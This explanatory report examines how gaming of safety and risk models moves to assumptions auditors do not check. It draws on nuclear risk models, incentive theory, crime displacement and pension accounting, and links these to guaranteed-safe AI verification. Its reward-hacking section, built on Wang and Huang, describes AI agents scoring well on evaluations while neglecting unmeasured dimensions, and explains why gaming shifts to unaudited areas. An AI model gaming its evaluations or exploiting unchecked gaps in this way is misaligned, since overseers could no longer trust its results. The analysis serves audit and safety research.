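# How gaming of safety and risk models shifts to the assumptions auditors do not check

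## What is a modelling assumption, and what does an auditor of a safety model check?

In many regulated industries, the party whose safety is being judged writes the model used to judge it. A nuclear operator calculates how often its reactor core might be damaged. A bank calculates how much it could lose on its loans, and its supervisor uses that estimate to decide how much capital the bank must hold. An auditor, who may be a supervisor, an inspector or a hired reviewer, examines the model before anyone relies on it. Every such model contains choices that no data settle, and the model's author has an interest in how those choices are made. *Assumption gaming* means choosing the defensible modelling assumptions that favour the author, without falsifying data. *Displacement* occurs when a new check on one kind of assumption causes more gaming of other kinds that the auditor does not examine.

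This also matters to AI safety researchers because some of the most ambitious proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on a formal model of the world, which a person or an AI system has to write.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave these proposals a common name and structure. They argue that testing can find failures in an AI system but cannot show that none remain. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three parts. The world model formally describes how a system and its surroundings behave, so a user can predict the effects of actions. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model.

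One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The safety specification requires the system to reject sequences that could go into a pathogen or a toxin. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Given both, the verifier must show that the risk of harmful use stays below a preset bound.

Formally, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to probabilities over the next action. A world model m maps a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It uses a set because some uncertainty cannot be reduced to a single probability. The safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

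The real world does not appear in ψ(π, m), so the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, however good the proof. If the model of structure and disease omits a way that a molecule can become toxic, the verifier can certify a dangerous sequence without making any mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Somebody has to assume a value for ε, and with ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the bound is about 37%.

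Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated for this approach. They argue that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They point out that developers in other safety-critical industries must state the assumptions behind a risk figure, which the regulator can then challenge. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open which assumptions a regulator will actually challenge.

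That question matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme on these methods, Ammann expects AI agents to produce formal proofs at a far larger scale than people can. As they do, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must then audit carefully. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that formal specifications translated automatically from ordinary language are usually well formed but often get the meaning wrong.

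### Eight classes of assumption

A modelling assumption is anything a model takes as given instead of deriving or measuring it. Nuclear engineers have thought about such assumptions for longer than most, because their models of reactor accidents combine thousands of component failures, few of which anyone has observed together. NUREG-1855, guidance published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2017, divides the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the model's input numbers, such as failure rates. Completeness uncertainty concerns risks that the model omits. Model uncertainty arises where analysts could represent something in several ways, "none of which is clearly more correct than another". Analysts typically deal with it by making an assumption, for instance about how a coolant pump's seals fail once they lose cooling.

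The NRC's phrase also describes the situation in which modellers can game assumptions, where no single approach is clearly correct. If one were, choosing another would be a mistake or a lie.

This report groups modelling assumptions by kind into eight assumption classes, because three types are too coarse to show which assumptions gaming shifts to. The eight classes cover most of what someone building a safety model has to decide. The examples below come mainly from the NRC and from Dalrymple and colleagues.

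| Assumption class | What the author settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | The size of each input number | The chance that a pump fails to start |
| Variables included | Which causes and effects appear at all | A reactor model without earthquakes, or without accidents during shutdown |
| Starting conditions | The state from which the prediction begins | The make-up of human cells, in a model of whether a molecule is toxic |
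| Time span | How far ahead the model runs | 24 hours of pump operation after an accident begins |
| Independence | Whether failures occur separately | Two sensors that never fail for the same reason |
| Bounds on disturbances | The worst outside interference the model allows for | What an attacker can and cannot do to a program |
| Human behaviour | How people act and react | Whether drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars |
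| Rare events | The weight of events with few or no records | Fires started by an earthquake, which an analyst may omit as negligible |

The choice of time span can look routine and still change a model's result substantially. A separate NRC handbook on risk assessment gives 24 hours as the standard period for which emergency equipment must run. A plant might depend on that equipment for much longer after an earthquake or a severe storm, but modellers usually keep the 24 hours if the plant reaches a safe and stable state in the model by then. A pump with a low, constant failure rate is about three times as likely to fail in 72 hours as in 24, so using the shorter period gives a lower probability of failure even when the failure rate is stated correctly.

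The classes are not sharply separated. The NRC concedes that changing a parameter value can amount to a small change in the form of the model. If investigators testing for displacement define the classes after seeing the data, they can make gaming appear to move or stay put by relabelling it.

### Gaming, falsification and honest error

Suppose a plant operator's model contains a suspiciously low failure rate for a pump. If the operator got that rate by deleting failures from the maintenance log, it falsified data, and an inspector with the original log can prove it.

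Now suppose the log is intact but ambiguous. A pump stopped during a test, and it is unclear from the entry whether the same fault would have stopped the pump from working in an accident. The NRC lists this as a common difficulty with maintenance records. Both readings are defensible, so an operator that picks one because it lowers the failure rate is gaming the assumption, while one that tries to pick the right reading and fails has made an honest error.

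A single entry cannot show whether an assumption is an honest error or gaming. Across many entries, honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, while gamed choices favour the author, probably more so when more money depends on the result. Even this test is weaker than it looks, because a whole profession can err in one direction for innocent reasons. The NRC's own plant models leave out failures of similar parts in different systems that share a cause. The NRC handbook calls this "nonconservative", meaning that it tends to understate risk, and attributes it largely to the way analysts code failure records in the database. The NRC is the regulator and has no reactor of its own to defend, so an assumption that makes the result look better is poor evidence of gaming by itself.

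To establish displacement, an investigator has to compare the periods before and after a new check and show that the check caused gaming to grow in another class of assumptions. If an author has gamed its independence assumptions for twenty years without ever being audited, that gaming is not displacement, because no check caused it.

### Two valves

A system has two valves in parallel, either of which can release dangerous pressure. Each fails to open with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

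Now suppose that 5% of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of grease or the same mistake by the same maintenance crew. Engineers write this share as β and call the method the beta-factor model. It splits each valve's failure probability p into an independent part, (1 − β)p, and a shared part, βp. Both valves fail if the two independent failures coincide or if the shared cause strikes:

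P(both fail) = ((1 − β)p)² + βp = 0.00095² + 0.00005 ≈ 0.000051

This is about fifty times the first figure. Doubling each valve's failure probability, while still assuming independence, raises the first figure only fourfold, to 0.000004. An author would have to understate each probability by a factor of about seven to lower the estimated risk as much as the independence assumption does.

Five per cent is a realistic share. Ma and Kvarfordt (2021) estimated such shares from the operating records of US reactors in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. The share is about 2% for pairs of components in general, and 4.8% for air-operated valves that fail to open in the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators. The highest is about 15%, for the moving screens that filter a plant's intake water, when extreme conditions outside clog them.

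| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both parts fail (p = 0.001) | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.000021 | 21 |
| 5% | 0.000051 | 51 |
| 15% | 0.000151 | 151 |

The multiple is roughly β/p, so it grows as the parts become more reliable. If the valves were ten times as reliable and the share stayed at 5%, the independence assumption would change the answer by a factor of about 500. An auditor who checks the failure rates but not independence misses the input with the larger effect on the answer, and that effect is greatest in systems with the most reliable components.

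Assuming that failures are independent can also make an AI system look safer than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues use the independence calculation to show how redundancy could strengthen a safety case. Their examples are a car's camera, radar and laser sensors, and a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. They state that the failures must be independent, but thick fog degrades a camera and a laser sensor together. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that when one AI system both predicts outcomes and chooses or scores actions, the two functions can fail together because they share training data and internal representations. Using different designs does not remove the problem either. Nuclear plants that have both motor-driven and turbine-driven backup pumps do so partly to prevent one fault from disabling both, but in 1998 the packing failed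 on both kinds at the Sequoyah plant.

### Why auditors check the failure rates

An assumption class is checked if the auditor's standard procedure examines it, and unchecked otherwise. The valve example helps explain why parameter values are so often checked. A valve with a failure probability of 0.001 should fail about once in a thousand recorded tests. If the true probability is seven times higher, it should fail about seven times, and an auditor can see the discrepancy in a single plant's records. But if 5% of a valve's failures have a cause shared with the other valve, both fail together only about once in 20,000 paired tests. An auditor with a thousand paired tests will almost certainly see no joint failure, whether or not the author's independence assumption is true.

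Pooling records across an industry gives auditors only limited help in checking an independence assumption. Ma and Kvarfordt count 164 shared-cause events in US reactors from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and every component in the group failed completely in only two of those 13. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves auditors with less data to check the assumption against.

Procedures have developed around the available data. The NRC describes methods for parameter uncertainty as "fairly mature", and says that analysts do not usually treat model and completeness uncertainty so formally. The American industry standard for reactor risk models requires analysts to consider shared design, maintenance and environment when they decide which components could fail together, but the NRC handbook notes that there is no guidance on how to do this. Auditors can also defend a challenge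 to a failure rate more easily, because they can point to a count of failures. To challenge an assumption that components fail independently, they have only an engineering argument, which the model author's engineers can answer.

The NRC considers more than parameters. In its guidance, it asks operators to identify the model assumptions that matter most to a decision and to test how much the result changes under credible alternatives. The weakness is that the operator's own analysts do much of the work of deciding which alternatives are credible.

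Audits of AI systems look likely to develop the same bias. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and gives an evaluation result and a training compute figure as examples. An auditor can verify a failure rate in this sense, but the claim that two safeguards fail independently is harder to verify because no record settles it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists what makes formal proofs good evidence, including sound proofs, a match between the verified model and the real system, and assumptions that a reader can trace. Tracing assumptions takes less work than testing them, and an auditor can confirm that every assumption appears in the documents, with a reference to where the proof depends on it, without assessing whether any of them is true.

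Wang and colleagues stress that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use. A model can fit every ordinary day on record and still contain an arbitrary assumption about what happens on a day when both valves stick.

### The displacement claim in seven premises

The claim that gaming moves to the assumptions auditors do not check combines several statements, and evidence could contradict any one of them.

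1. The author gains from a favourable result.
2. The author has defensible choices in several assumption classes, and a favourable choice in one class can make up for a less favourable choice in another.
3. The auditor's standard procedure examines some classes and not others.
4. The author knows, or can work out, which classes the procedure examines.
5. A new check on one class reduces gaming in that class.
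6. Gaming in unchecked classes then rises, and the check is the cause.
7. The rise cancels a substantial part of the check's effect on the model's final result.

Premises 1 to 4 describe a setting, and an investigator can often confirm them from rulebooks and published audit procedures. The example of the two valves supports premise 2 only by arithmetic. It shows that an assumption can change the result a lot, but not whether anyone takes advantage of this. Premise 5 fails if the check is ineffective, because the model's author then has no reason to shift the gaming to unchecked assumptions.

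Premise 6, displacement itself, is the hardest to establish. It requires measuring gaming, both before and after the new check, in a class of assumptions the auditor was not measuring. It also requires a comparison with authors who faced no new check, because modelling habits change over time anyway. An author may instead respond to the check by gaming less. Moving to another class takes effort and carries some risk of exposure, and an author already using every favourable assumption it can defend has no others to adopt.

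Premise 7 needs its own evidence because displacement can occur but be small. A check that loses a tenth of its effect to displacement is still worth having. But if a check leads the modeller in the two-valve example to stop halving the failure rates and falsely assume independence instead, the final figure is further from the truth than it was before.

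## Why would gaming move to other assumptions instead of stopping?

Checking one kind of assumption does not by itself give anyone a reason to game another. An author who could gain from a favourable time span could already choose one before the auditor started checking failure rates, and presumably did so as far as it was useful. To explain why gaming shifts, we have to say why the author would gain from going further after the check began. There are several possible reasons, and each holds only under particular incentives.

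### One check, two operators

Suppose a nuclear operator can make its plant look safer by shading three classes of assumption: failure rates, time span and human behaviour. Shading means gaming an assumption by departing from the operator's best judgement, and it is measured by the size of that departure. One unit of shading in any class improves the model's final result by the same amount. Shading a class by x creates a burden of x²/2 for failure rates, x² for the time span and 2x² for human behaviour. This burden includes analysts' time, arguments with reviewers and the risk of exposure, and it grows faster than x because the operator uses its easiest arguments first. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

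Suppose this operator's insurer cuts the premium by 4 for each unit of improvement in the result. The operator shades each class of assumption until one more unit would cost as much as it saves. If a class has already been shaded by x, the next unit costs x for failure rates, 2x for the time span and 4x for human behaviour. The operator therefore shades them by 4, 2 and 1, which totals 7 and costs 8 + 4 + 2 = 14.

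Another operator with the same costs gets nothing from an insurer but needs a licence, and its honest result falls 7 units short of what the regulator requires. The cheapest way to make up the shortfall is again to shade the three classes of assumption by 4, 2 and 1 units, so the two operators' models look the same. The last unit costs 4 in every class, so the operator cannot save money by shading one class less and another more.

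Then the auditor begins checking failure rates so thoroughly that neither operator can shade them at all.

| | Failure rates | Time span | Human behaviour | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operators, before the check | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Insured operator, after | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Licence applicant, after | 0 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 7 | 32.7 |

The insured operator does not change its shading in the other two classes. Another unit of shading in either class would still bring in 4 and cost more than 4, as before the check. The operator's total shading falls from 7 to 3, and the auditor keeps the whole benefit of the check.

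The licence applicant still needs 7 units, so it spreads them over the two remaining classes. Its final result is as misleading as before, and the check has only made the deception harder. Such cases can be compared by their displacement rate, which is the increase in shading elsewhere divided by the amount the check removed. The rate is 0 out of 4 for the insured operator and 4 out of 4 for the licence applicant.

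The extra expense can make the applicant stop, though. An applicant that values the licence at 25 was willing to pay 14 but will not pay 32.7. It gives up on the licence and stops all shading, including the 3 units in classes that nobody checks.

The applicant could also make the plant safer. Suppose real safety work costs 6 per unit of improvement. The applicant did none before the check, when its last unit of shading cost only 4. After the check, it raises its shading to 3 for the time span and 1.5 for human behaviour, where another unit of either would cost 6. This added shading closes 1.5 units of the 4-unit gap, a displacement rate of about 38%, and real work closes the other 2.5. A pass mark gives an applicant a strong reason to shift its gaming, but how much it shifts depends on the cost of real safety work.

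### When suspicion adds up

The insured operator did not respond, because shading one class made it no easier or harder to shade another. That is often unrealistic, since a reviewer may accept one favourable assumption but become suspicious of a model in which every judgement call favours the plant.

If the insured operator's costs also include a penalty of T²/2, where T is its total shading, and the insurer pays 11 per unit, the next unit of shading in any class adds T to the penalty. At T = 7 that leaves a gain of 11 − 7 = 4, so the operator again begins at 4, 2 and 1. When the auditor closes off failure rates, total shading and suspicion both drop, so the next unit in the other classes adds less to the penalty than before. The operator raises the time span from 2 to about 3.14 and human behaviour from 1 to about 1.57. It recovers roughly 1.7 of the 4 units it lost, a displacement rate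 of 43%.

With a penalty of kT²/2, the rate is

displacement rate = ks / (1 + ks)

where s measures how easily the operator can game the classes still open to it. To find s, divide 1 by each open class's cost multiplier and add the results, which here gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. If k is zero, the operator shifts nothing. As k grows, the rate approaches 1, the licence applicant's case. The rate is also higher when the remaining classes are cheap to game, so an auditor who closes one class and leaves several easy ones open should expect to lose more of the benefit.

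The same formula applies even when there is no penalty, if each unit of improvement is worth k less to the operator than the one before. Many real rewards probably diminish in this way. A company badly wants its first reductions in estimated risk and cares less about further ones once it has a comfortable margin.

Suspicion can also reduce gaming in classes that the auditor has not added to its procedure. If the check exposes years of flattering failure rates, the auditor may read the rest of the model more sceptically. Suppose this raises the cost of shading the other two classes by half. The original insured operator, which gains 4 per unit and faces no penalty on its total, then shades them by 1.33 and 0.67, for a total of 2 instead of the 3 it would otherwise have kept.

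### Substitutes and complements

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the general theory behind these examples. They wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when an employer can measure part of the work well. One of their illustrations is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

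In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, t₁, t₂ and so on, at a private cost C(t). The employer sees an imperfect measure of performance and pays αᵢ for each measured unit on task i. The agent works on each task until αᵢ equals the cost of one more unit of effort there. With two tasks, the effect of a change in the reward for task 1 on effort in task 2 follows by differentiation:

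dt₂/dα₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The subscripts denote second derivatives of the cost, so C₁₂ is how much extra effort on task 1 raises the cost of extra effort on task 2. The denominator is positive because costs rise at an increasing rate, so the sign of C₁₂ determines the direction of the effect. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and a higher reward for one draws effort away from the other. If it is zero, effort on task 2 does not change. If it is negative, the tasks are complements, and effort on both rises.

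For gaming, t₁ and t₂ are the amounts of shading in two classes of assumptions, and α₁ and α₂ are the gains from shading each. A new check on class 1 lowers α₁, and if the classes are substitutes, shading of class 2 then rises. C₁₂ is 0 for the insured operator with separate costs, and the penalty on total suspicion makes it equal to k.

Some assumptions in risk models are probably complements, meaning that gaming one makes it easier to game another. Suppose an operator leaves earthquakes out of its model. The omission also helps it defend the assumption that two valves fail independently, because an earthquake could disable both. If the auditor makes the operator put earthquakes back in, the independence assumption becomes harder to defend, and the operator may have to drop it.

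Holmstrom and Milgrom derive their best-known results for tasks that are perfect substitutes, meaning the agent's cost depends only on total effort. In their home renovation example, the homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how to divide them between speed and detail. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the builder to spend every hour on speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

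The equivalent advice to an auditor who cannot examine independence would be to examine failure rates less closely. That advice follows only if the modeller would do careful work unprompted and if care on one class of assumptions comes entirely at the expense of another. In the insured operator's case, easing the check would only bring back 4 units of shading.

### A limited budget of care

Unchecked assumptions can also get worse when nobody intends to mislead, because a team preparing for a new check on one class of assumptions may take time from its work on another. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a model of this kind of trade-off to explain reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. They present the model as an application of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

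Their main result rests on four axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation reduces these N dimensions to a smaller number, K.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite amount of effort, B.

Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The user values the sum of wᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), where wᵢ is the importance of dimension i. The agent behaves as if each dimension had a somewhat different weight:

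- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation rewards the dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

Here rᵢ is the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the agent follows the evaluation instead of the user's interests. The agent divides its effort so that, for every dimension it works on,

(agent's weight on i) × gᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ

where gᵢ′(eᵢ) is the extra quality from one more unit of effort and μ is the same number throughout. This is the first-order condition. If the left side were larger for one dimension than for another, the agent could do better by its own lights by moving effort between them.

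Wang and Huang compare this agent with an ideal one that uses the user's weights. In Proposition 1, they prove that the agent puts less than the ideal effort into every unrewarded dimension, provided both agents put some effort into each dimension, and that the user is worse off. The ratio of the agent's weight to the user's is 1 − λ for unrewarded dimensions and higher for all the rest, so when total effort is fixed, the unrewarded dimensions get less of it than they would from the ideal agent.

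Showing displacement requires a different comparison, of the same agent before and after a new check. Wang and Huang write in their introduction that each fix for reward hacking tends to bring new gaming in dimensions nobody was monitoring, but Proposition 1 does not establish that sequence without one more step. Suppose the evaluator starts to reward dimension j, which raises the agent's weight on j by λrⱼ and leaves its other weights alone. If μ stayed the same or fell, effort on j would rise and effort on no other dimension would fall, so total effort would exceed B. So μ must rise, and by the first-order condition effort on every other dimension must fall, including those the evaluator already rewards.

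For example, suppose a modeller has 90 hours to divide among failure rates, time span and human behaviour. The three matter equally (each w is 1), the reward for a checked class is also 1, λ is one half, and quality is the square root of the hours spent.

| | Failure rates | Time span | Human behaviour | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on failure rates only | 60 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours | 15.5 |
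| Check on failure rates and time span | 40 hours | 40 hours | 10 hours | 15.8 |
| Ideal division | 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours | 16.4 |

The new check takes a third of the hours away from human behaviour but still improves the model overall, because the hours it moves to the time span help more there than they did in failure rates.

Neglect is hard to tell apart from gaming when the assumption that takes the least work also makes a plant look safer. A modeller who runs out of time will probably leave out earthquakes or shared causes of failure, and both omissions lower the estimated risk.

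### Does finite evaluation assume the conclusion?

Wang and Huang chose their axioms so that no alignment researcher could deny them. Finite evaluation, read literally, is hard to deny, but it does not imply that an agent neglects anything. Suppose the evaluator reports a single number, the sum of every dimension's quality weighted by its true importance. One number is fewer than N, so the axiom holds, yet an agent that maximises this number does exactly what the user wants.

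The proof needs a stronger assumption than the axiom, which is that some dimensions earn no reward under the agent's weights. Under-investment follows from that in a few lines. The criticism that the proof assumes its conclusion is therefore largely fair, though it applies to the zero reward and not to the axiom as stated.

Wang and Huang object to using one overall score because it gives the agent only one direction in which to improve and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But if that direction is the user's own, the others do not need controlling. A better objection is that, to compute the ideal score, the evaluator would have to measure every dimension or else the final outcome. For the two valves described earlier, that means knowing how often both fail together, which test records rarely show. It is therefore realistic to suppose that some classes earn no reward in an audit of rare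 accidents. An investigator can check whether a particular audit fits that description by reading the audit procedure.

The axiom on effort requires only that effort be finite, but the derivation of displacement requires it to be fixed. A company that can hire more analysts at a constant hourly price keeps μ constant. In the example, it would spend 60 hours on failure rates, 60 on the time span and 15 on human behaviour, and none of the three would suffer. A large bank or utility preparing for an important audit may be able to do this, but a small team near a deadline cannot.

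The derivation also assumes that the auditor adds the new check while keeping the full reward for the old one. If the auditor instead splits the original reward equally between failure rates and time span, the modeller spends about 37 hours on each and 16 on human behaviour, up slightly from 15 at the start.

Work on one class of assumptions may also improve another. An analyst who rereads maintenance logs to correct the failure rates may notice that two valves failed on the same day for the same reason. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap weakens their result, but argue that some neglect remains as long as the overlap is imperfect.

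They add a fifth axiom for AI agents that use tools. Every tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does every pair of tools that interact, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. Assumption classes interact too, as those about earthquakes and independence do. The eight classes set out earlier form 28 pairs, and an auditor who examines each class separately could miss an assumption that is misleading only in combination with another.

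### Crime around policed places

Criminologists have often tested for displacement, the movement of crime around the corner that critics have long predicted when police concentrate on hot spots. Hot spots are small places, such as street corners, where much of a city's crime occurs. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of this approach, and could calculate effects on the surrounding area in 40 of them. The estimates pointed to less crime nearby in 29 tests and more in 11, but only one of the increases was statistically significant. The average reduction nearby was small, a standardised effect of 0.086, compared with 0.132 in the policed places. A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in 2018, as Braga and Weisburd (2020) report.

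The one significant increase came from an experiment with foot patrols in Philadelphia. The patrols reduced violent street crime by 23% where officers walked. Some of it moved to nearby streets, but the increase there was smaller than the reduction. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which advises police forces, says this is usually true in the minority of cases where crime does move.

Clarke and Weisburd suggest in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that places without extra police might benefit because offenders do not know how far the added risk extends and overestimate how much less rewarding crime has become. Similarly, an operator that sees the auditor recalculate failure rates from the original logs may expect a similar check on its time span and become more careful there too.

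The most important evidence against the view that displacement is rare comes from Bogotá. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. The experiment was about sixteen times the size of Philadelphia's, which covered 120 places. Crime fell modestly on the targeted streets, but some of it, especially property crime, moved nearby. Blattman and colleagues could rule out a total reduction of more than 2%. Braga and colleagues included an earlier version of the study in their review but criticised it because many of the streets were next to each other, so the treatment probably affected the comparison streets too, and because the categories for violent and property crime overlapped. These are real problems, but the results of such a large experiment are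 still a reason to hesitate before saying that displacement is rare.

Displacement is also hard to detect. Braga and colleagues warn that displaced crime can take many forms, and most of the studies they reviewed looked only at the immediately surrounding streets. A burglar who turned to fraud would not appear in those studies' data. Assumption gaming moves between kinds of assumption, so it resembles a change of crime more than a change of location. One of the reviewed experiments, on gun violence in St. Louis, did look for a switch to assaults without guns and found none, but one experiment is weak evidence.

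There are three reasons to expect more displacement from model authors than from street offenders. First, an operator can often read the audit procedure, which removes much of the uncertainty that Clarke and Weisburd rely on, unless the auditor keeps its checks secret or random. Second, moving is easier for an analyst, who needs only another defensible argument, than for a drug seller, who needs another corner with passing customers. Third, a licence applicant has to reach a threshold, which few burglars do. Pension accounting and tax enforcement are closer comparisons than policing, because the party under scrutiny reports its own figures. Research on policing does establish that negative displacement can happen, so a theory that always predicts a shift is wrong.

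### Conditions for full, partial, zero and negative displacement

Full displacement requires the most conditions to hold at once. It is most likely where an author has to reach a pass mark, so an investigator should look for it there before checking authors whose reward rises steadily with the result. The last column of the table shows the total shading of the time span and human behaviour. This total was 3 before the auditor prevented shading of failure rates.

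| Displacement | Conditions | Shading of the two unchecked classes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The author must reach a fixed result. Approval is worth the higher cost of gaming, the unchecked classes have enough defensible room, and real improvement costs more than further shading (above about 9.3 per unit in the example). | Rises from 3 to 7 |
| Partial | The gain from further shading falls, or the penalty for it rises, as total shading grows. Alternatively, the author has a target but real improvement becomes the cheaper option part of the way there. | Rises from 3 to 4.7 with a penalty on total suspicion, or to 4.5 with real safety work at 6 per unit |
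| Zero | The gains and costs of shading one class do not depend on the others, or the author has already shaded the unchecked classes as far as it can defend. | Stays at 3 |
| Negative | The check makes the author expect more scrutiny elsewhere, the assumption it removes was helping to justify another, or the target is no longer worth pursuing. | Falls from 3 to 2 if shading becomes half as costly again, or to 0 if the author gives up |

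## What happened when regulators scrutinised only some accounting assumptions?

When an auditor starts checking one class of assumptions, gaming in the other classes could in theory rise, stay the same or fall. Corporate pensions are one of the few settings where researchers have been able to see which happened. A company that promises its workers a pension estimates the cost itself, using assumptions it must publish every year. American regulators have scrutinised only some of these assumptions, so researchers can look for gaming in the others.

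### Three assumptions behind a pension cost

A defined benefit pension pays a retired worker according to a formula, usually based on salary and years of service. To report the pension's cost, the employer makes three main assumptions. The discount rate is the interest rate that converts future payments into today's money. Pay growth is the yearly rise in salaries the employer expects. The expected return is what the employer thinks the pension fund's investments will earn in the long run.

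Godwin (1996), in *Pension Accounting Choice*, uses an example from Fogarty and Grant to illustrate the first two. A 45-year-old earns $50,000, will retire at 65, and is expected to draw a pension of 70% of final salary for ten years. If pay grows by 3% a year, the final salary will be about $90,300 and the pension about $63,200 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the ten payments are worth about $388,000 at retirement and about $63,500 at the end of the current year, 19 years earlier. The employer spreads the $63,500 over the worker's 20 remaining years of service, so the cost for the current year is $3,176.

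| | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay growth 3% | $3,176 | $3,945 |
| Pay growth 2% | $2,613 | $3,246 |

Lowering the discount rate by one point raises the cost by 24%. If the employer also lowers its assumed pay growth by one point, the cost returns to within about 2% of its original level. An auditor who examined only the discount rate would conclude that the employer had become more cautious, although its reported cost had barely changed.

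The expected rate of return is an assumption about the fund's assets, not about the pensions promised to workers. The company multiplies the value of the fund by this rate and subtracts the result from its pension cost. For US companies before a rule change in 2017, the other parts of the pension cost averaged about $155 million, and an expected return of about $120 million reduced this to $35 million (Anantharaman, Chuk and Kamath, 2026, *Drawing the line*). If the $120 million was 8% of a $1.5 billion fund, assuming 9% instead would have cut the cost by another $15 million, or more than 40%.

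Outsiders have trouble correcting for such choices. Brown (2004), in *The Impact of Pension Assumptions on Firm Value*, estimates that changing the discount rate or assumed pay growth by one percentage point typically changes the total pension obligation by about 15%, but readers of the accounts cannot easily work out the exact amount. Many years usually pass before events show that an assumption was wrong, and the managers who chose it may have left by then. Brown finds that investors partly allow for this by treating a dollar of reported obligation as more than a dollar when the company has an incentive to understate it.

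### Two events with different targets

The most direct evidence of displacement comes from Naughton (2019), *Regulatory oversight and trade-offs in earnings management*. Naughton developed measures of discretion in each of the three assumptions, which is roughly the shading described in the earlier examples of nuclear operators. He then applied the measures to two regulatory events that each affected a different subset of the assumptions. One rule he considered was SFAS 132, the American standard on what companies disclose about their pensions.

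Around both events, companies used less discretion in the assumptions regulators had targeted and more in the others. This is the displacement between assumptions within one model that the seven premises describe.

Using two events makes it harder to attribute the result to an existing trend. Suppose companies had been using more and more discretion in one assumption for years, for reasons unrelated to regulation. After regulators scrutinised the other two assumptions, this trend could look like displacement. But the two events had different targets, so regulators scrutinised at least one assumption in one event and not in the other. A steady upward trend would not explain why discretion in that assumption fell when regulators scrutinised it and rose when they did not.

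Naughton's conclusion still depends on how well he measured discretion. No company publishes the assumption it would have chosen if it had no interest in the result, so a researcher has to estimate it. If the error in that estimate changes around the time of the scrutiny, an honest revision can look like gaming. Regulators also tend to step in when an assumption looks unusually inflated, and unusual values often return to normal on their own. This could explain part of the decline in the targeted assumptions, but not the increase in the others.

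A rise in discretion elsewhere does not show that companies recovered everything they had lost, which is the subject of premise 7. Naughton estimates that discretion in the discount rate and pay growth is about two to three times as effective at changing reported earnings as discretion in the expected return. A company that gives up some discretion in its expected return could therefore make up the loss with a third to a half as much in either of the other two. If regulators instead restricted both the discount rate and pay growth, the company would have to shade its expected return two to three times as much, which would be harder to defend. A regulator who can check only some assumptions should therefore expect to lose more to displacement by starting with the expected return.

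### The SEC's letter of 1993

An earlier episode better shows the size of the shift. By 1993, American interest rates had fallen to their lowest level in more than a decade, and many companies still used discount rates that no longer matched them. On 22 September, the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, wrote to a committee of the body that sets US accounting standards. The letter, reproduced in *Selection of Economic Assumptions for Funding and Accounting Valuations* (Shelton, Abelanet and McDaniel, 1994), said that SEC staff expected discount rates to reflect current interest rates, and suggested bonds with one of the two highest credit ratings as a guide.

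According to Godwin, this left an acceptable range of about 7% to 7.5%, and the SEC threatened an official inquiry into unreasonably high rates. Godwin sampled 600 companies, all with rates of 8% or higher, and their median rate in 1992 was 8.25%. At least half of them had to cut their rates by around one point to comply. Godwin cites an estimate that a cut of that size would cost an average company about 4.5% of its after-tax income.

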